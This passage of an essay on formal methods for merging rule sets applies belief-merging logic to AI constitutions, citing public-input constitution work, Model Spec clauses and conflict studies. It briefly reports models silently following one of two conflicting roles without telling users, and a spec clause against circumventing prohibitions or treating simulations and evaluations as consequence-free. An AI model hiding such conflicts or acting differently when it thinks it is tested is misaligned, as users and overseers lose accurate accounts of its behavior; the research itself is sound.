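If a round marks no rule while some are left, the algorithm declares the set inconsistent. The layer it removes last has the highest priority. The algorithm treats a rule as general if it is consistent with all the others in the situations where it applies, and as more specific if it conflicts with them there, in which case it should prevail.

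The paper tests this on two abstract pairs of rules, one with an exception and one with a violation. The assistant's rules have the same structure:

| Rules | What they require in the second rule's circumstances | Why the second rule stays for another round |
|---|---|---|
| (⊤, s), (m, ¬s) | answer; do not answer | the requirements contradict each other |
| (⊤, ¬p), (p, t) | do not leak; tell the person | the first requirement contradicts the leak |

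In both cases the algorithm removes the general rule first, so the second rule ends up in the higher layer. This is right for the exception, which should override the general rule. It is less convincing for the leak, because a merge that has to drop a rule will drop the ban on leaks before the duty to report them.

Booth and colleagues point out that the two pairs get their layers for different reasons. They also list variants of the algorithm, including one that tests only whether the requirements are consistent with each other. With the simplest output operation, this variant would distinguish the two pairs by putting the leak rules in the same layer while still ranking the exception above its general rule.

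### The min and max mergers

The min merger first sorts each group's rules into layers. It then pools the groups' top layers, adds their second layers, and so on, stopping before the pooled rules become inconsistent by the algorithm's standard. If one group writes a general rule, (⊤, s), and an exception for minors, (m, ¬s), while another writes only the general rule, the merger keeps all the rules and ranks the exception above the general rule. The second group's omission therefore does not override the first group's exception.

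A group can also lose its general rule in the merger because it wrote an exception. Suppose the second group instead wants the assistant to answer nobody, so it writes only (⊤, ¬s), which goes in its top layer. The first group's top layer contains its exception for minors, and its general rule, (⊤, s), is in its second layer. The two top layers are consistent because both rules call for refusals, but adding (⊤, s) creates a contradiction. Under the merged rules, the assistant therefore refuses everyone. If the first group had left out its exception, the two general rules would both have been in the top layer, and neither would have taken effect.

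This happens because the merger treats layers with the same number as equally important across rule books. If it numbered the layers from the bottom, the two general rules would be in the same layer, and only "refuse minors", which the groups agree on, would survive.

Another problem is that one conflict removes its entire layer and everything below it. Suppose one group writes "always warn" and "if the question is medical, answer it", and another writes "if the question is medical, do not answer it". All three rules are in top layers and two of them conflict, so the min merger returns no rules, although nobody opposed the warnings.

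The max merger combines every rule of one group with every rule of the other, joining their conditions with "and" and their requirements with "or". From "if the user is a minor, refuse" and "if the question is medical, answer", it produces "if a minor asks a medical question, refuse or answer". This rule has no effect, because the assistant obeys it whatever it does. The merged rules also don't cover adults with medical questions or minors with other questions, although in each case only one group had a rule and the other had no objection.

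Merging also weakens compatible rules. "Medical question: warn" and "medical question: refer" become "medical question: warn or refer", even though the assistant could do both. IC2, the postulate that merging keeps all the rules when they are compatible, was meant to prevent this loss. Pigozzi and van der Torre consider the approach preliminary and say it is unclear whether it sheds light on merging norms or mainly tests how far existing operators can be extended.

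### Weights that mean the same to everyone

The two mergers take their names from possibilistic logic, which gives each formula a weight between 0 and 1 that represents its certainty or priority. A behavior that breaks none of a group's formulas scores 1 for that group. Otherwise, it scores 1 minus the weight of the highest-weighted formula it breaks. A merging operator combines the groups' scores for each behavior, for instance by taking their minimum, maximum or product.

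Suppose two groups want an answer with weight 0.6, and a third wants no answer with weight 0.7:

| Behavior | Scores for groups 1, 2, 3 | Minimum | Maximum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answering | 1, 1, 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| not answering | 0.4, 0.4, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |

The minimum favors the third group because its weight is the highest, and would do so no matter how many groups with weight 0.6 opposed it. The maximum gives a tie. The product favors answering, because each additional group that wants an answer lowers the score for not answering. The product is therefore the most promising of the three for groups that want the result to depend on how many of them are on each side. Booth and colleagues conjecture that a version of the product exists for conditional rules, but they do not construct it.

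All this assumes that 0.7 from one group means more than 0.6 from another. The third group may just tend to give higher numbers. If it wrote 0.9, the product for answering would fall to 0.1, and it would outweigh the other two groups. Groups that wanted to use weights would have to base them on a shared standard. They could agree on reference cases, such as 0.9 for rules whose breach could kill someone, or give every group the same total weight to divide among its rules. A fixed total would stop a group from rating every rule as vital, but a group that cares about only one rule could put all its weight on that rule.

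### Priorities and exceptions in the law

Cholvy and Cuppens, whose work Pigozzi and van der Torre review, resolve conflicts by an order of priority that someone has to supply. In their example, one rule requires secret documents to be kept in a safe, and another requires documents unused for five years to be burned. An old secret document stays in the safe if the first rule has priority and is burned if the second does. The weaker rule can still apply where the two don't conflict, so even when the first rule has priority, old documents that are not secret can be burned.

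Pigozzi and van der Torre call the priority order a strong assumption. They also observe that both rules belong to the same organization, so the problem may be making one rule book coherent rather than merging several. A single organization can have someone with the authority to rank its rules, but independent groups would first have to agree on the ranking. If they disagree about which rule matters more, they will have the same disagreement about how to rank them.

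Grégoire started from the agreement between Belgium and France that prevents double taxation. According to the same survey, he classified common kinds of legal rules with exceptions and analyzed how each pair combines, both within one legal system and across two. He then proposed a merging operator for rules with "abnormality propositions". These are extra propositions that switch a rule off when true, as in "if the question is medical and the case is not abnormal, answer".

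The result depends on whether the drafters give the rules separate abnormality letters or a shared one. In the earlier case, one group exempts minors from its rule about answering and another exempts people taking an exam. If each rule has its own letter, a minor who is not taking an exam switches off only the first rule, and the second still requires an answer. If the rules share a letter, either exception switches off both. A shared letter seems closer to what the groups would want if neither had thought of the other's exception. Separate letters are better if the second group considered minors and decided to answer them.

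Pigozzi and van der Torre criticize Grégoire's operator for combining only rules with the same consequence. The operator could therefore merge the rules of two groups that both want the AI to answer and list different exceptions, but not those of a group that wants it to answer and a group that wants it to refuse.

Judges sometimes avoid a conflict by reinterpreting a term. In a real court case described in the survey, a statute banned dogs from certain premises, while a higher principle protected blind people from having to give up their guide dogs. A judge normally may not rewrite a statute, but can conclude that the word "dog" in it was not meant to include guide dogs. Input/output logic can model this with a separate set of definitions that translates facts into legal terms before the rules apply. The statute stays the same, but under a new definition, a dog counts as a "dog" unless it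 is a guide dog. Groups writing rules for an assistant could do the same with a term such as "medical question" if they agreed on who may change the definitions.

### Dropping the most general rules first

Chacón and Pino Pérez (2012), in *Exploring the rationality of some syntactic merging operators (extended version)*, also rank rules by how exceptional they are. A base consists of facts and simple if-then rules, and conclusions come only from applying the rules forward from the facts. A rule is exceptional if its condition leads to a contradiction with the rest of the base. Removing the rules that are not exceptional, then repeating this with what remains, gives a series of increasingly specific bases.

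In one example, mollusks have shells, cephalopods are mollusks without shells, and nautiluses are cephalopods with shells. The first step removes the rule that mollusks have shells. The second removes the rules about cephalopods and leaves those about nautiluses.

If all the groups' bases and the constraint μ are consistent together, the merge returns everything that follows from them. Otherwise, it revises each base separately, using the first base in the series that is consistent with μ, and returns only the conclusions that all the revised bases share.

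This gives the intended results in both cases where the Hamming distance failed. If every group writes "answer" and "minor: do not answer", and μ includes the fact that the user is a minor, the revision drops the general rule and the assistant refuses. If every group bans leaks and adds the fallback rule, and μ includes the fact that a leak has happened, the assistant tells the person.

Groups that disagree get far fewer conclusions, because every conclusion has to be unanimous. If two groups want an answer and one does not, the merged result contains no rule either way. A fallback rule also disappears after a leak if even one group omitted it. Counting broken clauses instead let a single group's fallback rule decide when no other group opposed it.

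Revision by rank can also drop rules unrelated to the conflict. If a group writes "answer", "add a warning" and "minor: do not answer", the presence of a minor removes both the answer and the warning, because those two rules are equally general. A refinement called hull revision restores the warning by adding back rules that fit with μ. This requires searching for maximal consistent subsets, which can take exponential time, while revision by rank runs in polynomial time.

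The simpler version satisfies counterparts of IC0, IC1, IC2 and IC4, and the refined version satisfies all of these except IC4. Both fail IC3, but this matters less because the fault lies in the definition of equivalence, not the operator. Chacón and Pino Pérez call two bases equivalent if the same facts follow from them. By this definition, "medical question: warn" and "medical question: refer" are equivalent until someone asks a medical question, since nothing follows from either before then. A merge should not treat these two rules alike.

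### Defaults as part of the language

Logic programs can state an exception inside the rule itself. The rule s ← q, not m means that the assistant answers a medical question unless something establishes that the user is a minor. Under answer set semantics, one finds out what such a program implies by testing candidate sets of letters:

1. Assume that exactly the letters in the candidate set are true.
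2. Delete every rule whose "not" condition this assumption violates, and strike the "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. Check whether the candidate is a smallest set that satisfies what remains. If so, it is an answer set.

With the fact q, the program has the answer set {q, s}, so the assistant answers. After someone adds the fact m, the only answer set is {q, m}, so s is no longer a conclusion. Nothing in the program implies that users are adults, and the group does not have to rank its rules.

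*A General Approach to Belief Change in Answer Set Programming* (Delgrande, Schaub and colleagues, 2009) defines merging for answer set programs. Most earlier work dealt with updates, in which later programs take precedence over earlier ones. Almost all of those approaches had trouble with updates that add no information, which should leave a program unchanged.

Comparing answer sets directly would not work, because two programs with the same answer sets can have different ones once someone adds the same rules to both. Suppose one program contains the rule "answer or refer", and another contains the rules "answer unless you refer" and "refer unless you answer". Both have the same two answer sets, one with only an answer and one with only a referral. If "answer if you refer" and "refer if you answer" are added to each, the first program requires both actions and the second has no answer set.

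Delgrande and colleagues therefore compare pairs of sets (X, Y), where X is contained in Y. Y must satisfy the program, and it determines which "not" conditions hold. X must satisfy the rules that remain after those conditions are evaluated. Two programs have the same pairs exactly when they have the same answer sets no matter what rules one adds to both. This equivalence suits IC3 better than one based only on the programs' current conclusions.

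Their basic merging operator takes the pairs allowed by a program of constraints and selects those closest to the groups' programs. It satisfies counterparts of IC0 to IC5 and IC7, but the paper proves none for IC6 or IC8. The operator's complexity class is no higher than that of the revision operator it builds on, and the paper includes encodings that let existing solvers compute it.

The operator treats one difference as smaller than another only if the other contains it, regardless of how many letters each includes. Delgrande and colleagues defend this because counting letters can lead to arbitrary distinctions when nobody knows what the letters stand for. But the operator also ignores how many groups favor each option. If two groups require an answer and one forbids it, neither option is closer to every group, so the operator keeps both.

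In a logic program, however, a tie favors the outcome that has no letter of its own. The merged program here contains no rules, so its only answer set is empty, and an assistant that acts on answer sets would not answer. The minority gets its way because the drafters chose a letter for answering. If they had chosen one for withholding the answer, the same tie would lead the assistant to answer. A second operator in the paper, arbitration, avoids this when two groups disagree. Its result contains an explicit choice rule, with one answer set in which the assistant answers and another in which it does not.

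Merging logic programs still fails to handle fallback rules. If a group's program forbids leaks, adding "if you leak, tell the person" does not change the program's pairs, because none of them contains a leak. After a leak, the basic operator leaves open whether to tell the person, and the merged program's only answer set contains the leak but no message. Default negation can handle exceptions to a rule, but handling violations requires something like input/output logic, which keeps each rule as a separate pair of condition and obligation.

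### When later rules replace earlier ones

Groups will also want to change their merged rules later. Pigozzi and van der Torre summarize work on revising norm systems, which distinguishes adding a norm, amending a code to accommodate a conflicting norm, and removing a norm together with whatever implies it. Drawing on legal practice, Governatori and Rotolo also distinguish annulling a norm, which also cancels its past effects, from abrogating it, which leaves those effects in place.

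Norms are harder to revise than beliefs because there may be several ways to narrow a rule without removing it. Suppose a code contains (⊤, a) and (a, b), which together always require b, and the legislator wants an exception to b in circumstances c. Restricting the first norm to cases without c would also remove the duty to do a in circumstances c, while restricting the second would leave that duty in place. Logic alone does not determine which is right. Boella and colleagues tried to apply the standard postulates for removing beliefs to pairs of norms, and found that the six basic ones are consistent with some input/output logics but not with others.

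Recent deontic logics can resolve conflicts between norms automatically. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) model an agent who must track what someone else wants as that person adds exceptions and changes their mind. They list specificity, date and authority as the familiar criteria for resolving conflicts.

The calculus separates what a person has said from what one may infer about that person's norms. An obligation extends to more general actions, so someone who must help cook must also cook. A prohibition extends to more specific actions, so someone who may not help cook may not help cook vegetables. A later statement blocks these inferences where it conflicts with them. If your sister says you must help cook on Monday, and then says you cannot help cook in the morning, helping on Monday morning is forbidden, but the obligation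 still holds for the rest of Monday.

Olson and colleagues prove that their rules resolve direct conflicts of this kind in favor of the later statement. They also show that some apparent conflicts are not conflicts. For example, "You must cook on Monday" and "helping cook in the morning is optional" can both stand, because one can meet the obligation by cooking in some other way. The more specific norm does not have to override the general one. A merging method that included this analysis would discard fewer rules.

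The calculus follows the norms of one agent or normative system, so as it stands it is not a merging method. If three groups submitted their rules one after another and the calculus treated them as a single speaker, the last group would win every direct conflict, even against the other two. If the groups submitted their rules at the same time, the calculus would have no order to use. It would be more useful after a merge, when the groups jointly adopt an amendment and want to know which of their earlier rules the amendment replaces.

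## Could real AI constitutions be merged this way?

Every merging method so far starts from rules in a formal language, but published constitutions are long prose documents. The projects that have combined many people's principles for an AI model used votes, clustering and language models. A merging operator could take over one step in such a project. People would still have to turn the prose into formulas, choose the letters and decide who counts as a group. (The translations into logic below are new, as are calculations without a named source.)

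### Voting on statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the full method. The organizers recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. On the online platform Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers then removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275.

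An algorithm sorted the participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted, and it found two. Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The product protects the smaller group. Suppose group A contains four fifths of the participants, and a statement is supported by 95 percent of group A and half of group B. Overall support is 86 percent, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. To decide how many statements to keep, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until the public constitution had as many ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

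"Collective Constitutional AI" compared two language models, one trained on a constitution written with public input and the other on a constitution written by the developer, Anthropic. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

The score treats each statement separately, so a set of statements can pass even if no assistant could follow all of them. Suppose six statements each require a different element in every answer, such as a source or an opposing view, and a seventh sets a length limit that leaves room for only five elements. Every participant notices the conflict and rejects exactly one statement. If the rejections are spread evenly across the seven statements in both groups, six sevenths of each group agree with each statement, so every statement scores 0.735 and passes. With two groups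 and this cut-off, such a conflict requires at least seven statements if all participants are consistent and vote on everything.

A merging operator would replace the scoring and the cut-off. Each statement could become a letter meaning "this rule is in force", and a participant's base would list the rules they agreed with and the negations of those they disagreed with. If μ states that the seven rules cannot all be in force, the sum operator with the Hamming distance returns the seven ways to drop one rule. The result is consistent, but someone still has to choose which rule to drop.

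Without a constraint, the same operator adopts every statement that more participants accept than reject, a much lower threshold than 0.723. The organizers could instead merge two bases, one for each opinion group's majority view. If the groups disagreed on ten statements, the sum operator would leave all ten open. Leximax would return all 252 outcomes in which each group prevails on five. Neither result is a complete set of rules, but the organizers could see from either one what the groups still have to negotiate.

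The operator also needs a constraint that records which statements conflict. Ninety-five ideas form 4,465 pairs, and checking every pair would still miss the conflict among the seven statements, because any six of them are compatible.

### Summarizing reasons and values

*Collective Constitutional AI* asked people for rules directly. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, present a method called Grounded Constitutional AI that extracts principles from what people have already written. It uses two datasets. In HelpSteer2, people chose between two AI responses and explained their choice. In the PRISM survey, people described the principles that AI should follow in general. The method has four steps:

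1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles.
2. An algorithm groups similar principles into clusters. For the survey answers, it uses a form of clustering meant to keep smaller groups' values represented.
3. A language model summarizes the principles nearest the center of each cluster.
4. The method scores the summaries and keeps the best. Principles from HelpSteer2 score well if they predict which responses people preferred, and those from PRISM if the statements in their cluster are close in meaning.

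Bell and colleagues took five principles from each source and compared the resulting constitution with one from an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from people's choices without using their reasons. Of 51 survey participants, 41 preferred the new constitution for their own use and 10 the old one. For governing AI across the US population, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie. On coherence, meaning that the principles can coexist without contradiction, 25 preferred the new one, 9 preferred the old one and 16 saw no difference.

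Another 50 participants rated single principles without seeing either whole constitution. They did not significantly prefer one constitution's principles over the other's. Bell and colleagues conclude that approval depends on how principles work together. This is a reason to let groups compare whole rule books. Neither a vote on statements nor the sum operator lets them do that. With the Hamming distance and bases that just list letters, the sum operator adds up disagreements letter by letter, and only the constraint links one letter to another.

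A merging operator could replace the fourth step, using the summaries from the third step as candidate rules. However, it would require a record of who accepts which candidate, and nobody has seen the candidates at that stage. Bell and colleagues warn against treating their scores as evidence of support and recommend that stakeholders discuss and ratify the constitution. If the organizers showed the candidates to the contributors and recorded which ones each person accepted, those records would provide the belief bases for a merge.

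### Putting published clauses into logic

OpenAI's Model Spec is a useful test for translation because it contains both firm rules and appeals to judgment. Since October 29, 2026, OpenAI has organized it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the previous one and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

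Here are three clauses from the new Model Spec, in paraphrase, and one from Claude's constitution:

| Clause | Formula | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Do not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly (Model Spec) | ¬c | c: the model gets around a prohibition |
| Treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise (Model Spec) | ¬i → e | i: someone explicitly tells the model otherwise; e: it treats side effects as real |
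| If a life is at risk, refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information (Claude's constitution) | l → (g ∨ b) | l: a life is at risk; g: the model refers the user; b: it gives the information |
| When appropriate, raise considerations the user may have overlooked (Model Spec) | p → v | p: raising them is appropriate; v: the model raises them |

The firm prohibition on circumvention is the easiest to write because it is a single negated letter. A drafter could put it in μ so that no group's rules can override it. Deciding what counts as getting around a prohibition is harder, and that has to be done before the logic can be applied.

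Translating the clause on side effects into logic can lose some of its emphasis. The original adds that the rule applies even if the task appears to be a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. This is logically redundant, because ¬i → e already covers those cases. The drafters presumably included it because a model might otherwise assume that nothing in a simulation matters. But under IC3, the postulate that only meaning counts, the merge must ignore this emphasis.

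Suppose another group writes "in a simulation, do not treat side effects as real", or s → ¬e. Together the two formulas imply that every simulation comes with an explicit instruction. This is the usual failure of conditional rules written as plain formulas. If μ includes the fact that the task is a simulation without such an instruction, the sum and leximax operators return a tie between e and ¬e.

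The emergency clause is fairly easy to translate into logic, but not as a Horn rule, because its conclusion contains "or". It holds regardless of the deploying business's instructions, so a drafter can put it in μ before merging those instructions. But it holds only by default, so the drafter also needs one of the methods for defeasible rules.

The last formula is correct but almost useless. Two groups could disagree completely about when it is appropriate to question a user's decision and still both write p → v. The operator would find no conflict, because the formula doesn't specify when p is true. In an example from the Model Spec, a user wants to send an angry email that they might later regret. The model may point this out but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. The rule "do not refuse to send the email merely because you predict regret" is easy to formalize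 because it concerns a recognizable action, but choosing when to speak up takes judgment.

"Harm" divides in a similar way. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking foreseeable consequences into account. A list of prohibitions can express the boundaries, but a letter that can only be true or false can't express how large or likely a consequence is. The opening goals of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also refer both to serious harm to users or others and to legal and reputational harm to the company. A single letter h would combine these two kinds of harm, which a group might want to rank very differently.

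Orders of authority translate better into belief merging. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Merging one level at a time, with each result as the constraint for the next, reproduces this order. In the medical question, suppose the company requires a warning with every referral (r → w), the developer wants no warnings ({¬w}) and the user wants a detailed answer, a warning and a referral ({a, w, r}). Combining the company's rule with the developer's leaves 000 and 100. Of these, 100 is closer to the user's wish, so the assistant answers in detail without a warning or referral. Merging the developer's and user's wishes as equals would instead return 111 under both sum and leximax, which would override the developer.

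This order settles conflicts between parties who instruct the model. It does not help groups that want to write the top level together, because they have equal authority there. Some lower-level rules also depend on judgment. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override certain principles, which a single propositional letter can record, but that context alone can override the weakest defaults.

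Reasons and examples in a constitution can guide the translation even though they do not become formulas themselves. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that the preamble should help resolve ambiguity in applying the rules, and a drafter could use it in the same way to choose between two possible formulas. An example is already close to a formal object, because it describes one behavior in one situation and marks it as right or wrong. Its usefulness depends on how hard the case is. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples because the considerations in them point to the same answer, so they don't show what the model should do when those considerations conflict.

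### How often published rules conflict

A single company's rules can contain conflicts that its drafters did not notice. To find them, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They sampled 150,000 pairs of these values and had language models write requests where no response could fully satisfy both. In one, a user asks for a board-meeting paragraph that promises a 50 percent saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats.

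Removing near-duplicates left over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different behavior, not because the rules are at fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, with three language models as judges. All five models failed to comply in 1.1 percent of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1 percent of scenarios where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed with each other. When five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. The researchers examined such cases and found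 principles that contradicted one another.

Merging addresses this kind of conflict once μ includes the facts of the case. Suppose a rule book contains "leave out caveats if the user asks" and "add a caveat if a claim is uncertain". Given the facts of the board meeting request, the two rules conflict, and the merging operator has to determine which one prevails. A stress test could supply a list of cases for the groups to use in merging, so they would not have to imagine every combination of circumstances themselves.

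Merging helps much less with ambiguity. The three judges received the same Model Spec and the same answers, but any two of them agreed only about 70 percent of the time. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues traced much of this to different readings of the principles. Judges who read a clause differently would probably also translate it into different formulas, and an operator would then merge rules the groups never intended.

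Zhang and colleagues also found very different answers that all complied with the Model Spec, so the rules did not distinguish better answers from worse ones. A merged base can have the same weakness, because an operator that returns several behaviors treats them as equally good.

### When different constitutions fit the same choices

Organizers might want to infer each group's rules from its choices, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write principles. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, give reasons for caution. They had language models derive principles from three datasets of people's choices between AI responses, then tested how well the principles predicted choices the models had not seen. Different methods produced constitutions with substantially different content that predicted the choices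 about equally well. A refined method improved the individual principles but raised accuracy only from 64.5 to 65.5 percent, where guessing would give 50.

The result of a merge could depend on which of these constitutions the organizers used as a group's base. Bell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who tells an AI model about "a flurk in my glooben". An annotator prefers the longer of two requests for clarification. Their written reason was that the shorter one sounded dismissive, but from the choice alone, one might infer that they value detail. Groups should therefore write their own bases or at least approve them.

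Clifford and colleagues also compared ways of applying a fixed constitution, and one comparison comes close to testing a merging operator. In one method, a language model read all the principles and chose the better response. In another, a language model judged separately whether each principle favored response A, favored response B or did not apply, and the majority decided. The second method is equivalent to the sum operator with one letter, "A is better", if each principle counts as a base and principles that do not apply leave the letter open.

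| Principles | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the majority vote | How often the two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 60.7% | 73.4% |
| Refined | 65.5% | 64.6% | 78.4% |

With the refined principles, the explicit rule did almost as well as the language model, but the two methods disagreed on more than a fifth of the choices with the same constitution. Clifford and colleagues conclude that one should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it. Merging supplies an explicit way to combine principles, which a plain list lacks, but it does not make the individual principles clearer. When two different language models both classified a principle as relevant, they agreed on which response it favored 73 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for repeated runs of the same model.

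### What language models do with unresolved conflicts

If the groups leave contradictory rules in a constitution, the AI model has to deal with them each time they apply. In *Silent Arbitration*, a November 2026 study, Lee, Kum and colleagues gave language models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as helpful and cautious, or risk-seeking and risk-averse. They tested eight pairs on five small to mid-sized models, with 20 ordinary tasks per pair. They also asked each model directly whether the two roles were compatible.

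When the models were asked directly, 96 percent of their responses mentioned the conflict. In the ordinary tasks, half of the responses did not mention it, and only 7 percent stated that the model could not fully satisfy both roles. The models followed one role and dropped the other in 45 percent of responses, compromised in 30 percent, addressed the roles separately in 23 percent and refused in 2 percent. Even among the compromises, 35 percent leaned towards one role.

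An earlier benchmark, *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap for more concrete instructions. It added contradictory requirements to requests, such as asking for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3 percent at detecting conflicts, on a measure that counts both missed conflicts and false alarms. But it alerted the user in only 45 percent of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. The models in both studies are weaker than the best ones available now, so the exact rates may be out of date.

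These results strengthen the case for resolving conflicts while drafting. A group that loses under a merging operator can see that it lost, on which letters and by what margin. If conflicting rules stay in the text instead, a group may believe that its rule succeeded when the model actually follows another. This advantage disappears when the operator returns a tie, because the model again has to choose between the options. The groups could then add a tie-breaking rule or instruct the model to tell users about the conflict.

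### An operator or a language model as drafter

Groups could also give their rules to a language model and ask for one combined text. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested a related procedure for ethical dilemmas. Three AI agents represented the person making the decision, the person most affected and a third party. They argued, gave their final positions and asked for changes to a first proposal. A moderator model then wrote a second proposal that addressed all their requests, and each agent voted on it. The agents reached full consensus 95 percent of the time. Rejections came mainly from agents representing parties whose interests the proposal seriously harmed.

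This procedure can find solutions that an operator cannot. For the medical question, a moderator might suggest a detailed answer that ends with the signs that should prompt a visit to a doctor. Both sides might accept this, but an operator could not produce it, because an operator can only choose among behaviors that the letters already express, and none of the eight interpretations describes this one. The high rate of consensus is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the agents were language models with no members to answer to and no interests of their own, and real groups might reject the same proposals.

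An operator returns the same result whenever the groups enter the same bases, letters and constraint, while a language model may write a different text on a second attempt. The wording of the request to the model can also influence which side benefits. Lee and colleagues found that changing how the same two roles were presented affected the models' resolution of the conflict almost nine times as much as an ordinary paraphrase did. But if a language model translates the groups' prose into formulas, the operator's result is only as repeatable as that translation.

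The operator's decision is also more transparent, because anyone can recompute the table of distances and check why 100 beat 110. A language model can generate an explanation of its compromise, but the explanation may not describe what led to the text, and a text that reads like a compromise can favor one side. However, people who have not studied distances may understand a written argument better than a table.

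The language model's clearest strength is handling vague terms. It can work with "serious harm" without a definition, propose a definition, or offer cases on which the groups may differ. But it can also use the vagueness to produce a text that everyone accepts because each group reads it differently. A merging operator does the same when drafters represent a disputed term with a single propositional letter, as with "appropriate" above.

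The two methods could work together. A language model would suggest letters and translate each group's rules, and each group would check its own translation against concrete cases before submitting it. The operator would then select the behaviors, and the language model would write them up as prose. The groups could test the final text by giving it to several models and checking whether the models' answers match the selected behaviors. Nobody appears to have tried this, so it is unclear how many errors the checks would catch.

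### Who chooses the letters, the constraint and the groups

An explicit merging operator shows how the rules are combined, but the people who prepare its inputs make other decisions beforehand. Huang and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. They chose the population, wrote 21 initial statements, set the rules for removing other statements and based the length of the public constitution on Anthropic's existing one. They also list alternatives to the cut-off, such as keeping every statement and weighting each one in training by its score.

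Huang and colleagues' handling of duplicate statements is the closest parallel to choosing letters. They merged similar statements by hand so that an idea would not gain weight by appearing several times. Giving one action two letters likewise gives it extra weight under the Hamming distance. In both cases someone has to judge when two phrases mean the same thing. In their study, two people separately divided the public statements into distinct ideas, then settled their differences by discussion. Groups could choose letters the same way, with one person from each side, and fix the list before anyone submits a base.

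The constraint μ needs even more care, because it overrides every group. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model could not do so. In a merge, this judgment would appear in μ as a fact about what is possible. An assistant that can send emails could report a crime, so such a constraint can become outdated and exclude an option that some groups want. It would help to label each part of μ as a law, a fact, a definition or a developer's choice, and to let groups challenge each part separately. Legal requirements would then need a source, and the developer would have to defend its own choices without presenting them as laws or facts.

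An organization can gain weight by splitting into several groups, or lose it by joining with an ally. The opinion groups in *Collective Constitutional AI* reduce this problem because they are based on voting patterns rather than membership. A new organization with the same views would probably land in an existing cluster. But the number of groups then depends on the clustering method. If it split one of the paper's two groups into two with nearly identical views, the sum operator would favor that side instead of treating both sides equally.

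Organizers could at least test how much these choices matter by rerunning the merge with synonyms combined or separated, with disputed parts of μ removed, and with allied groups counted once or several times. Rules that appear in every result do not depend on these choices. The groups would then only have to argue about the choices that change the result.

### Computing the result for a large rule book

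The tables in the medical question list every interpretation, which becomes impractical as the number of letters grows. Sixty letters allow about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ interpretations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 36 years.

The main operators do not require such a list. A satisfiability solver is a program that finds an interpretation that makes a formula true or proves that none exists. To compute the sum operator with the Hamming distance, one can use the solver to check whether any behavior that satisfies μ has a total distance of at most k, halving the range of k each time. With three groups and 60 letters, the total cannot exceed 180, so eight runs are enough to find the minimum. One more run can check whether the merged rules imply a particular formula, by searching for a behavior with the minimum total that violates it.

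Leximax needs more questions because it must find the largest distance, then the next largest, and so on. For the same three groups, 18 questions are enough. Both operators are in the complexity class Δ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable number of such questions. The sum operator is also in the smaller class Θ₂ᵖ, because the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the largest possible total.

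Operators based on all maximal consistent subsets are harder to compute. A pool of clauses with 20 separate contradictory pairs has 2²⁰, or about a million, maximal consistent subsets. Checking whether a conclusion holds in all of them is in the class Π₂ᵖ, one level up in the polynomial hierarchy. Searching for hidden conflicts in a rule book is similarly hard, because the solver has to find circumstances in which every behavior breaks some rule.

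A solver can still take exponential time to answer a single question in the worst case, but modern solvers often handle formulas with many thousands of letters. Software for merging also exists. In *SAT Encodings for Distance-Based Belief Merging Operators* (2017), Konieczny, Lagniez and Marquis translated the sum, leximax and leximin operators into formulas for such solvers and tested them on timetabling problems with hundreds of letters.

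These methods could therefore handle a rule book with dozens of letters. If each of the 95 ideas in the public constitution became a letter and each of the 1,002 participants submitted a base, the sum operator would need 17 questions to find the minimum total, and leximax would need up to about 7,000. Collecting the inputs would take much more work. Each participant cast about 38 votes on average, so most would have no recorded view on many of the letters, and the operator would count every missing answer as indifference.
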